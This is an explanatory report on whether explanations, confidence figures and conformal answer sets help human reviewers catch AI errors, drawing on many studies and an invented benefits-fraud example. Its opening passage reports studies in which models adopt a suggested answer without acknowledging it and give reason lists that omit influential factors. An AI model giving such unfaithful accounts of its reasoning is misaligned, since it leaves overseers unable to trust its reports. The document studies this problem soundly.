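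In a 2025 experiment described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues added a suggested answer to the question. Models often adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task.

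A short list of reasons can also leave out an important factor. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to match invented bank clients with financial advisers and name the three client features that mattered most. The researchers then changed each feature in turn. In 57.6% of cases, changing some unnamed feature altered the recommendation more often than changing the least influential named feature.

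That test is demanding because it compares the strongest of fifteen unnamed features with the weakest of three named ones, using only three trials for each. In a second task, which usually left at most one unnamed feature to compare, the rate was 25.8%. The lists did contain information, since across all the client features, the ones that models named most often were generally also the ones that most affected their recommendations.

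In medicine, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19.2% of the symptoms that models cited influenced their answers. This figure may be too low if the test removed symptoms one at a time. When either of two symptoms would support the same diagnosis on its own, removing one doesn't change the answer, even if a doctor would rightly mention both.

The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They showed one model a decision made by another and asked it to predict the other's decision in a slightly different case, first without the other's explanation and then with it. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11–37% of the wrong predictions. These explanations also helped more than ones that other models wrote for the same decisions. But 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five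 predicting models got the slightly different case wrong.

These findings are compatible because an explanation can convey most of a model's decision rule and still omit a factor that changes a few decisions in a hundred. An officer could reasonably use the explanation to learn what the model mainly considered, but the absence of religion from it isn't evidence that religion played no part. This experiment also doesn't show how much a human reviewer would learn, because other models made the predictions.

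Some systems calculate a feature list by conventional methods and use a language model only to put it into words, which can introduce new errors. In a credit example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the text correctly called the borrower high-risk but reversed three of the four effects that could be checked. It said the borrower's age, income and reason for borrowing had raised the risk, when all three had lowered it. It also left out the loan amount, which had raised the risk. Software can catch such mistakes by comparing the text with the original list. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that does this for each feature's rank, direction and value.

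### Models simple enough to read

Deployers could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly, such as a points system or a short decision tree. The explanation is then the actual calculation, and anyone with the inputs can repeat it by hand. The Dutch inspectors found the swapped formulas in OxRec because they could compare the code with a published formula. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) adds that staff can learn how such a model behaves. In its clinic example, a linear model's factors match the categories that staff already use, and each has a stable effect. A chat assistant's reasons change when a nurse updates a test result, but staff cannot predict or check the change.

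The evidence suggests that simple models are often only slightly less accurate than complex ones, although the usual objection is that they miss complicated patterns in the data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies. In 16 drug-research tasks, Johansson and colleagues found that complex models were more accurate, but that the loss of accuracy from using a readable one was limited. In real policy settings, Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off. They also found that readable models weren't inherently easier to explain, which weakens the case for choosing them automatically.

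Newer readable designs perform nearly as well as the best complex models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested models that make each prediction from a visible set of weights on past cases. Over 55 datasets, the best of them averaged about 82.9% accuracy, against 83.3% for the strongest comparable complex system. *XNNTab* (2025), also meant to be readable, matched the complex models on some datasets and fell slightly below XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, on others.

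But these aren't points systems that an officer could work through by hand. The first design uses a neural network to judge which past cases are similar, so a reviewer can see which cases counted but not why the network judged them similar. Averages over many datasets also don't show what a particular city would lose, so a city would have to test both kinds of model on its own claims.

If the city found a similar loss of half a percentage point, the readable model would make five more mistakes per 1,000 claims. It would be worth using if it helped officers correct at least five more mistakes, after subtracting any new ones they made.

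## Experiments on whether explanations help people correct a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people correct more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. The 3,800 online participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula: $350,000 for each bathroom, plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000.

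Every participant could read the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bedrooms. Some groups had a model that used two features and others had one that used eight, but the researchers built both to give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments in the study. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model looked rather than how accurate it was.

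### Four experiments with a strange apartment

In experiment 1, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. They did not learn what these twelve had sold for.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The extra bathrooms pushed the model's prediction to about $1.5 million. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they were confident the prediction was much too high and treated a lower estimate from a participant as a correction.

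Participants who saw the formula could tell that the error came from adding $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, which few buyers would pay. The researchers expected these participants to correct the model better than the others, but they stayed closer to its prediction.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | How much closer people stayed to the wrong prediction if they saw the workings |
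|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, near the US median | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 |

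The effect sizes in the last column are calculated from the published test statistics. A gap of 0.37 standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary, is modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the workings would be closer to the model's prediction about 60% of the time.

In dollars, the difference looks larger. In experiment 4, without a warning, people who saw the model's workings estimated $1.43 million on average, and people who didn't estimated $1.32 million. The first group took roughly $70,000 off the model's price and the second about $180,000. With the warning, both groups estimated $1.27 million.

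Another odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. In experiment 1, people with any version of the model estimated the apartment's price less accurately than people with no model, though more accurately than the model did. Among people with a model, those who saw its workings were less accurate than those who didn't, by about 0.36 standard deviations. However, their estimates weren't significantly closer to the model's prediction, so this result is harder to interpret.

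People's price estimates for the ten ordinary apartments were off by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 to $248,000 with it. Seeing how the model worked made little difference on these apartments, and everyone would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's estimates.

### Distraction or misplaced trust

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that seeing the model's workings overloaded people with information and made them less likely to notice the apartment's strange layout. The eight-feature formula may have done this, since the people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. But the harm also appeared in experiment 4, where the formula had only two weights and a constant. Distraction seems a better description of that case, because people working through a calculation may not stop to ask whether the apartment makes sense.

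The effect of the warning fits this account but doesn't prove it. The warning gave everyone the crucial fact, so it could have closed the gap whatever its cause. It also lowered the estimates of people who had never seen the formula.

People may also have anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction, though this can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained when experiment 4 left out the guess. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed more accurately, with an average error of $132,000 against $206,000 or more in the other groups. For an apartment the model overpriced, an accurate guess was far too high, and it stayed on the screen while people made their own estimates.

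Experiment 3 suggests that people should judge a case before they see the model. Participants had already looked closely at every apartment once before they saw the formula. But the experiment also dropped the guess and shortened the training, so it doesn't show which change mattered. Judging first could also make people slower to accept a model's corrections, as the Douglas County teams' responses to surprising scores suggest.

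People who saw the model's workings didn't consistently follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. If the workings had simply made them trust the model more, they would have followed it more closely there too. In experiment 1 they followed it slightly less closely, ending up about $160,000 from its predictions on average, compared with $148,000 for people who didn't see the workings. In experiment 3 they followed it more closely, moving 64% of the way from their own estimate to the model's, while the others moved 55% to 60%.

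Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, also found little sign that explanations increased trust. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day didn't significantly increase the share of people who chose to use it, although letting people adjust its predictions did.

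People may also learn to estimate prices the way the model does. In a pilot for experiment 3, participants who saw the two-feature formula began making first estimates similar to the model's before seeing its prediction. This is useful when the formula is right, but someone who has learned from it that a bathroom is worth $350,000 will overprice the same apartments as the model.

Unlike these experiments, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) recorded where people looked. Sixteen hospital staff, twelve of them ward managers or assistant managers, wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or rejected a system's suggestions for changing a shift plan. Each person handled six suggestions with a short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. The explanations raised the median share of viewing time spent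 on the suggestions from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

Participants looked at the screen for about 162 seconds on average in both conditions, so they seem to have read the explanations in time they would otherwise have spent studying the plan. With sixteen people, though, the change in time could be due to chance. The plan is where a manager would notice a bad suggestion, such as one that leaves a night shift without an experienced nurse.

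Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but participants may have checked less even though the need remained. Either is possible, because participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions in both conditions and the study didn't measure whether the suggestions were good.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Ward managers and doctors have relevant knowledge that online participants lack, which might help them recognise a bad explanation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to AHRQ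 PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, each clinician saw six predictions, three of them systematically biased.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data* reports that the unbiased model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model significantly lowered their accuracy. The explanations showed that this model was using irrelevant information, but they didn't significantly help, according to Healthcare Dive.

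Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A benefits officer faces the same difficulty. If a feature list puts address changes at the top, she has to know that the model relied on them most, and also whether they are a sensible reason to suspect an overpayment. If she doesn't know whether the reasons are sensible, an accurate list of bad ones may look as convincing as a list of good ones.

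The trial is strong evidence that a biased model can mislead professionals even when they are shown an explanation. It is weaker evidence that explanations don't help them, because each clinician saw only three biased predictions and a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small benefit.

The results of other medical experiments depend heavily on which cases the researchers included. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced its prediction. The gain from adding the highlights was too small to distinguish from chance.

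*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so people could get a perfect score by accepting all of the advice. An explanation that made them trust the AI more would look like a success, even if it also made them accept more wrong advice in other settings.

### What the pooled studies show

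Results from single experiments vary with the task and the cases, so pooled results are a better guide to the typical effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. Among the 7,706 participants in the relevant comparison, AI advice with an explanation improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person given explanations would be more accurate about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

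Advice with an explanation beat no help at all by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

The small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for problems such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting. In studies with a high risk of bias, explanations added 0.28 standard deviations. In those with a low risk, the gain was only 0.05 and wasn't significant, though a small benefit is still possible because the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. Excluding the high-risk studies lowers the overall figure to 0.07, which just misses significance.

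The type of explanation didn't clearly matter. Feature lists added 0.11, similar past cases added 0.07 and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

These figures describe overall accuracy, so they can't show separately how explanations affected overrides of right and wrong outputs.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, used a stricter standard, comparing people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. They call an advantage over both "strong synergy", and a score of zero means the pair only matched the better of the two. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the average score was −0.23. The pairs still beat people working alone by an average of 0.64, so AI usually helped people, but the pairs usually didn't outperform the AI alone.

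Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks, models and participants.

Whether people or the AI did better alone was a much better predictor of synergy. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed them. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

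The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an office might gain more from training its reviewers in the work itself than from showing them explanations. But the bird experiment didn't vary people's skill, and the bird task differs from the hotel review task in many other ways.

### Explanations with and without outcome feedback

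Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the synergy figures and recorded each experiment's design. In a typical experiment, participants came for a single session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases. Only ten papers included *outcome feedback*, where participants learned the right answer after each case.

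Synergy averaged +0.30 when people received both explanations and outcome feedback, but −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

An invented example shows why reviewers might need both. Suppose a city's software flags 200 claims. The income gap tops the feature list for 100 of them, and 80 of those flags are right. Address changes top the list for the other 100, and only 40 of those flags are right.

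| What the officer has | What she can learn | Best she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list, no feedback | That there are two kinds of flag | Follow every flag: 120 right decisions |
| Feedback, no feature list | That 60% of flags are right | Follow every flag: 120 |
| Both | That flags based on address changes are usually wrong | Clear those and follow the rest: 140 |

An officer with the list but no feedback might also guess wrongly. If she decided that income gaps were the weaker reason and cleared those claims instead, she would make only 60 right decisions. An explanation lets people divide cases into groups, but without feedback they have to use intuition to judge which group is less reliable.

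This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is still tentative. The +0.30 estimate comes from only 24 results, and its 95% interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. The −0.31 estimate is firmer, with 148 results and an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. The estimated difference between the two is 0.60, with an interval from zero to 0.94.

None of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between different experiments. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen tasks that people were already better at, which would raise synergy by itself. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the earlier study's other factors alongside feedback, and the pattern held. This makes a simple confound less likely but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

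The true effect of feedback could also be larger than the reported figures, because most papers average performance over a whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned anything. In three studies with data for each case, people moved towards the better-performing AI over time only when the task gave them informative signals.

Some feedback also leaves out the cases that matter. In the apartment experiments, people learned the true prices of the ten practice apartments, all of which had ordinary layouts. They could learn from these that the model was fairly good, but not how it priced an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

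### Offices where the answer comes late

In the experiments with feedback, participants saw the right answer after each case. A child-protection worker, by contrast, might wait two years to find out whether the outcome the model predicted occurred. By then she has handled thousands of other referrals and probably won't remember what the screen showed. The decision may also have changed the outcome, since help may lead a family to do better. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

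Other outcomes never reach the reviewer, and the missing ones aren't random. Suppose a benefits officer reviews 100 flags, follows 60 and clears 40, and investigators examine only the 60. She may hear that some of the people she sent for investigation owed nothing, but she won't hear about anyone she cleared who was overpaid. If she learns from this feedback alone, she will see only one kind of mistake and may become too ready to clear claims.

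In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a task that resembles casework. Their 179 participants decided on loan applications with the help of a model's predictions, before and after seeing an explanation. The style of explanation and the accuracy figure participants saw for the model each had a significant effect.

But each person handled only four applications, and the model was wrong on two of them, although participants read that it was 96% or 63% accurate. The researchers had also made up details such as income and credit score, half of them at random, so a real lender's experience would have been less useful than usual.

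People have good reason to stay alert when a model is wrong half the time. In an office where 95% of flags are correct, an officer could review a dozen in a row without finding a mistake. She would probably check less carefully than someone in an experiment, and she would have more correct flags to overturn by accident. Long queues and tight deadlines would make this worse. Laboratory results may be too optimistic in these respects.

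The experiments may understate the benefit of explanations in other respects. People in the apartment experiments could only read the screen, while an officer can phone an employer or open a file. An explanation might prompt her to do so, as in Marta Keller's case. An experiment can't measure this benefit if it gives people nothing else to look up. The child-protection trials took place in real offices with real files, but they varied access to the score, not to an explanation.

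A city could give its officers feedback without waiting for new outcomes by having them practise on claims that investigators have already settled. For each claim, officers would see the original flag and feature list, make a decision, and then learn the answer. The practice claims would have to include the failures that officers need to recognise. If one flag in fifty involved a four-weekly payday, a random set of thirty practice claims would more likely than not contain none, so the city would have to add some deliberately. It would also have to tell officers how rare these cases are in real work, so that they don't suspect them too often.

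## Confidence and uncertainty: how they are calculated and how reviewers use them

Without feedback, an officer has little chance to learn which flags to doubt. A confidence figure could help her because it shows how likely each output is to be right. But the figure can be low for several reasons, and each requires a different response.

Some of the uncertainty comes from chance. Whether the authorities remove a child from home within two years depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a parent losing a job, and even a perfect model couldn't predict them all. A model can also have too few similar cases to learn from. If a city's past claims include nobody who is paid a share of a fishing boat's catch, the model's estimate for such a claimant is close to a guess. The data may also be wrong. For example, a rent may be recorded as €0 only because the landlord never sent a form.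 More past cases would improve the estimate for the fisherman, and a phone call would settle the rent, but neither more cases nor corrected data would help much in predicting what happens to the child.

A single probability doesn't separate these problems and may leave some out. Marta Keller's 61% doesn't reflect any doubt about the data, because the formula treats every input as correct. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, describes another division, between absence of evidence and conflicting evidence, that may suit clinicians better. The fisherman's case lacks evidence, while a claimant whose payslips contradict her bank statements has plenty of evidence, but it conflicts.

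### What a risk of 35% leaves open

Suppose the software gives each of 200 claims a 35% probability of overpayment, and investigators later find 70 overpayments among them. The figure was exactly right for the group, but this good calibration doesn't show why the model gave all 200 claims the same probability. The 70 overpayments may have been obvious to anyone who saw the payslips, and the model lacked that information. Or the outcome may have been unpredictable for all 200 people.

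A reviewer can't tell from the percentage alone whether further checking is worthwhile. By the time an officer looks, an overpayment has either happened or not, so opening the file may well move her estimate close to 0% or 100%. In Douglas County, a score of 20 also meant a predicted rate of 35%, but for a future removal, so reading more records might change the estimate much less.

### Calibration in ten bands

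Calibration compares stated probabilities with actual rates. It is perfect if, for every probability b that the model states:

P(overpaid | stated probability = b) = b

Few claims receive exactly the same probability, so developers usually group them into bands. Here are 2,000 invented claims with known outcomes:

| Band | Claims | Average stated probability | Overpaid | Actual rate | Gap (points) |
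|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 600 | 5% | 36 | 6% | 1 |
| 10–20% | 400 | 15% | 60 | 15% | 0 |
| 20–30% | 240 | 25% | 60 | 25% | 0 |
| 30–40% | 200 | 35% | 70 | 35% | 0 |
| 40–50% | 160 | 45% | 72 | 45% | 0 |
| 50–60% | 120 | 55% | 66 | 55% | 0 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 65 | 65% | 0 |
| 70–80% | 80 | 75% | 56 | 70% | 5 |
| 80–90% | 60 | 85% | 45 | 75% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 32 | 80% | 15 |

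The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of claims, is 1.1 percentage points. It looks excellent because half of the claims are in the two lowest bands, where the city takes no action. In the top band, one flag in five is wrong, although the confidence shown on screen implies one in twenty.

Good calibration also doesn't make a model informative. About 28% of all these claims were overpaid, so a model that gave every claim a 28% chance of being overpaid would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help reviewers choose between them.

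When probabilities are both informative and calibrated, reviewers can apply their own standards to them. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this works even for people who weigh errors differently from the model. For example, if a city considers a wrongful stop twice as bad as a missed overpayment, its officer should act on a flag only when the chance that it is wrong is below one-third. At 61% confidence, Keller's flag has a 39% chance of being wrong, so the officer should clear the claim if she knows nothing else.

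Many neural networks produce probabilities that are far too high. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied language models that place puzzle pieces according to a person's description. GPT-4.1's raw probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of its placements were right. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a constant chosen to fit known outcomes. It lowered the average to 53% but didn't help to separate right placements from wrong ones. When a right placement was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher probability 64% of the time before the correction and 62% after.

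A model that is well calibrated overall can also be badly wrong about a subgroup, such as claimants paid every four weeks. If the 60–70% band contained 100 claimants, and two of the ten paid every four weeks had been overpaid along with 63 of the other 90, the overall rate would still be 65%. A gap this large in a group of ten would occur by chance about once in 200 times, so a developer who checked hundreds of subgroups would expect some false alarms. Methods exist for calibrating many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues note that they often need impractical amounts of data.

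A model can report its highest confidence in cases where it has the least data. Suppose a claimant who declares €1,000 a month also receives a €3,000 redundancy payment, giving her an income gap of 3. If she hasn't moved and was last checked ten months ago, Keller's formula gives her a 99% probability of overpayment. But if no past claim had a gap above 1.5, the city has no evidence for that figure, because the formula is only extending a trend from smaller gaps. Poelitz and colleagues saw a related failure when they added look-alike pieces to the puzzle. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely increased.

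### Conformal prediction with nine settled claims

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose the city has a second model that suggests why tax records and declared earnings disagree. It splits a total probability of 100% among undeclared work, pay timing, a record matched to the wrong person, and an employer's mistake. Conformal prediction doesn't require these probabilities to be calibrated.

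The developer takes nine settled claims that weren't used in training. For each one, the developer calculates a "nonconformity score", which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Sorted from best to worst, the nine scores are:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

The city accepts an error rate α of 20%. With n settled claims, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. For a new claim, the set includes every answer with a nonconformity score of 0.70 or less, or equivalently a probability of at least 30%.

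For Keller, the model gives 50% to undeclared work, 35% to pay timing, 11% to a wrong match and 4% to an employer's mistake. Her set is "undeclared work or pay timing". This would help the officer more than the flag alone did, because the officer could use a payslip to tell the two apart.

If the city wanted an error rate of 10%, the threshold would be the ninth score, 0.90, and Keller's set would also include a wrong match. For 5%, the threshold would be the tenth score, which doesn't exist, so every set would have to contain all four answers.

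The method works because, if the new claim comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest. Formally, the claims must be "exchangeable", meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

The guarantee is that if the city repeatedly drew nine settled claims and one new one, and calculated a new threshold each time, at least 80% of the sets would contain the right answer. This doesn't mean that Keller's set has an 80% chance of being right, and the guarantee doesn't apply separately to four-weekly claimants. For example, if the sets covered 82% of 900 monthly claimants and 62% of 100 four-weekly ones, overall coverage would still be 80%.

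Nine claims might also be unrepresentative by chance. About one in fourteen samples of this size would produce a threshold with long-run coverage below 60%. With a thousand settled claims, coverage would usually be within one or two percentage points of 80%. But a larger sample can still be biased, for example if it includes only claims that somebody chose to investigate.

Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes describe a guarantee that holds on average as if it held for each individual. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a paper on skin lesions, says the method provides an uncertainty bound for each individual, which is useful for personalised healthcare. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

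Coverage is also a poor measure of a set's usefulness, since a set that lists every possible answer always contains the right one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels several experts gave each sample. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. For lung cancer patients whose sets are inconclusive, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* recommends closer monitoring or more tests rather than a change of treatment.

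### Experiments with probabilities

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people sorted noisy images into 16 categories, such as bear or oven. Each person judged 192 images, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all the options, shaded according to the classifier's confidence in each.

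The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the classifier was better than people and lowered them by 23% when it was worse. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, this is a rise to about 73% or a fall to about 64%. The display had no significant effect when the classifier was about as good as people.

The display also made people more likely to change their answers after advice from the worst classifier, and less likely after advice from the best. The researchers suspect that poor calibration caused this, because the worst classifier also had the least reliable confidence figures. However, the study design can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the reported analysis adjusts for image noise but not for differences between people, so the effects may be less certain than they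 look.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from showing people an AI's probabilities. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles. They scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Those who saw probabilities did best, but not significantly better than those who saw only the prediction. In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school entrance test. They scored 48.5% when they saw only the prediction, 47.0% with probabilities, and 72.5% with the model's written reasons, which readers can check step by step, unlike a percentage.

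People may also pay little attention to the figures, like the Colorado caseworkers who ignored the displayed placement rates. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

### Experiments with answer sets

The results for conformal sets are better, at least for people who would otherwise get a fixed list. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, judging the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets that varied in size. The top-three lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally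 often.

Participants did better with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. But the model alone scored 67.2% on that task, and it was also more accurate than the assisted participants at classifying names. Nobody in the trial saw probabilities, so the results can't show whether sets are better than a confidence figure.

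Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, made that comparison with 600 people, who each labelled 16 images from a choice of 1,000 labels. The researchers had distorted many of the images with heavy blur, snow or frost, so they no longer resembled the data used for calibration. These are the estimated accuracy rates for distorted images that the model found hard:

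| What people saw | Images with smaller sets (about 30 labels) | Images with larger sets (about 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with probability | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten with probabilities | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The sets did better than the probability displays in both columns, but they did better than having no AI only in the first. On distorted images that were easy for the model, the sets gave the worst results, with people scoring 79.5%, compared with 89.6% when they saw the top answer and its probability. Luck may also have improved the results for the sets, because the guarantee didn't apply to distorted images. The sets for the chosen hard images contained the right label 90% of the time, but for other selections of images the figure tended to be about 80%.

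Calibrating each group separately so that all have the same coverage, as a deployer might do to treat them equally, can make the benefits of prediction sets more unequal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from a test with another 600 people. When participants identified people's occupations from photos, ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photos of younger people and 8% for photos of older people. With equal coverage, the odds rose by 37% for the younger group and fell by 9% for the older one, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

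This is probably because the model performed worse on the older group. To raise coverage there, the method had to add more answers to each set, and longer sets helped people less. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead, though the sets may then miss the right answer more often for some groups.

### Hedging in words

Language models can express doubt in a sentence, such as "I'm not sure this is the piece you meant." Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of GPT-4.1 placing puzzle pieces for a partner and asked what they would do next in the partner's position. Each person saw one version of the messages:

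| What people saw | Would accept wrong moves | Would accept right moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

The well-placed hedges worked, but the researchers placed them using the right answers, which no office would have. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty would have made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. People would have rejected 50% of wrong moves, up from 43% with the description alone, but also 40% of right moves, up from 21%.

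This study tested hedging under unfavorable conditions. On the moves in the study, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes, so the hedges carried almost no information. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. Hedging worked better in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, where phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately.

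In the puzzle study, the plain description had a clearer benefit than the model's own hedges. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, with almost no drop in acceptance of right ones, because people could compare what the model had done with what its partner had asked for.

### Do people have to be good at the cases where the model is unsure?

In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice but didn't make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the fact that people also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. This suggests that showing the AI's confidence improves decisions only when people do well on those cases.

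Reviewers can use confidence figures to decide which flags to follow and which to judge themselves, but this improves decisions only if they are more accurate than the algorithm on the flags they judge. Suppose an officer has 100 flags at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and the figures are accurate. If she follows every flag, she makes 150 right decisions. If she follows the 90% flags and judges the others herself, she makes 165 right decisions with 75% accuracy on those, but only 145 with 55%.

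Confidence can also help by stopping a reviewer from overriding correct outputs. If 90 of 100 confident flags are correct and she overturns ten at random, she will be right on 82 of them on average. If she follows all 100, she will be right on 90, however poorly she judges the other cases.

The evidence is consistent with this second route. *Why not both?* (2025) had 112 people guess whether someone earned more than $100,000, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Their accuracy rose mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident, and hardly changed when the reverse was true. However, participants who saw no confidence figure improved in the same way, so displaying the figure may not have caused the rise. In Cresswell and colleagues' 2024 trial of conformal sets, the same items tended to be hard for both people and models, and the sets helped most when they contained a single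 answer.

The claim is therefore too strong if "helps" means that people do better than they would with the output alone. It is closer to the truth if "helps" means that they do better than the model, because someone who follows every confident output can outperform the model only on the remaining cases.

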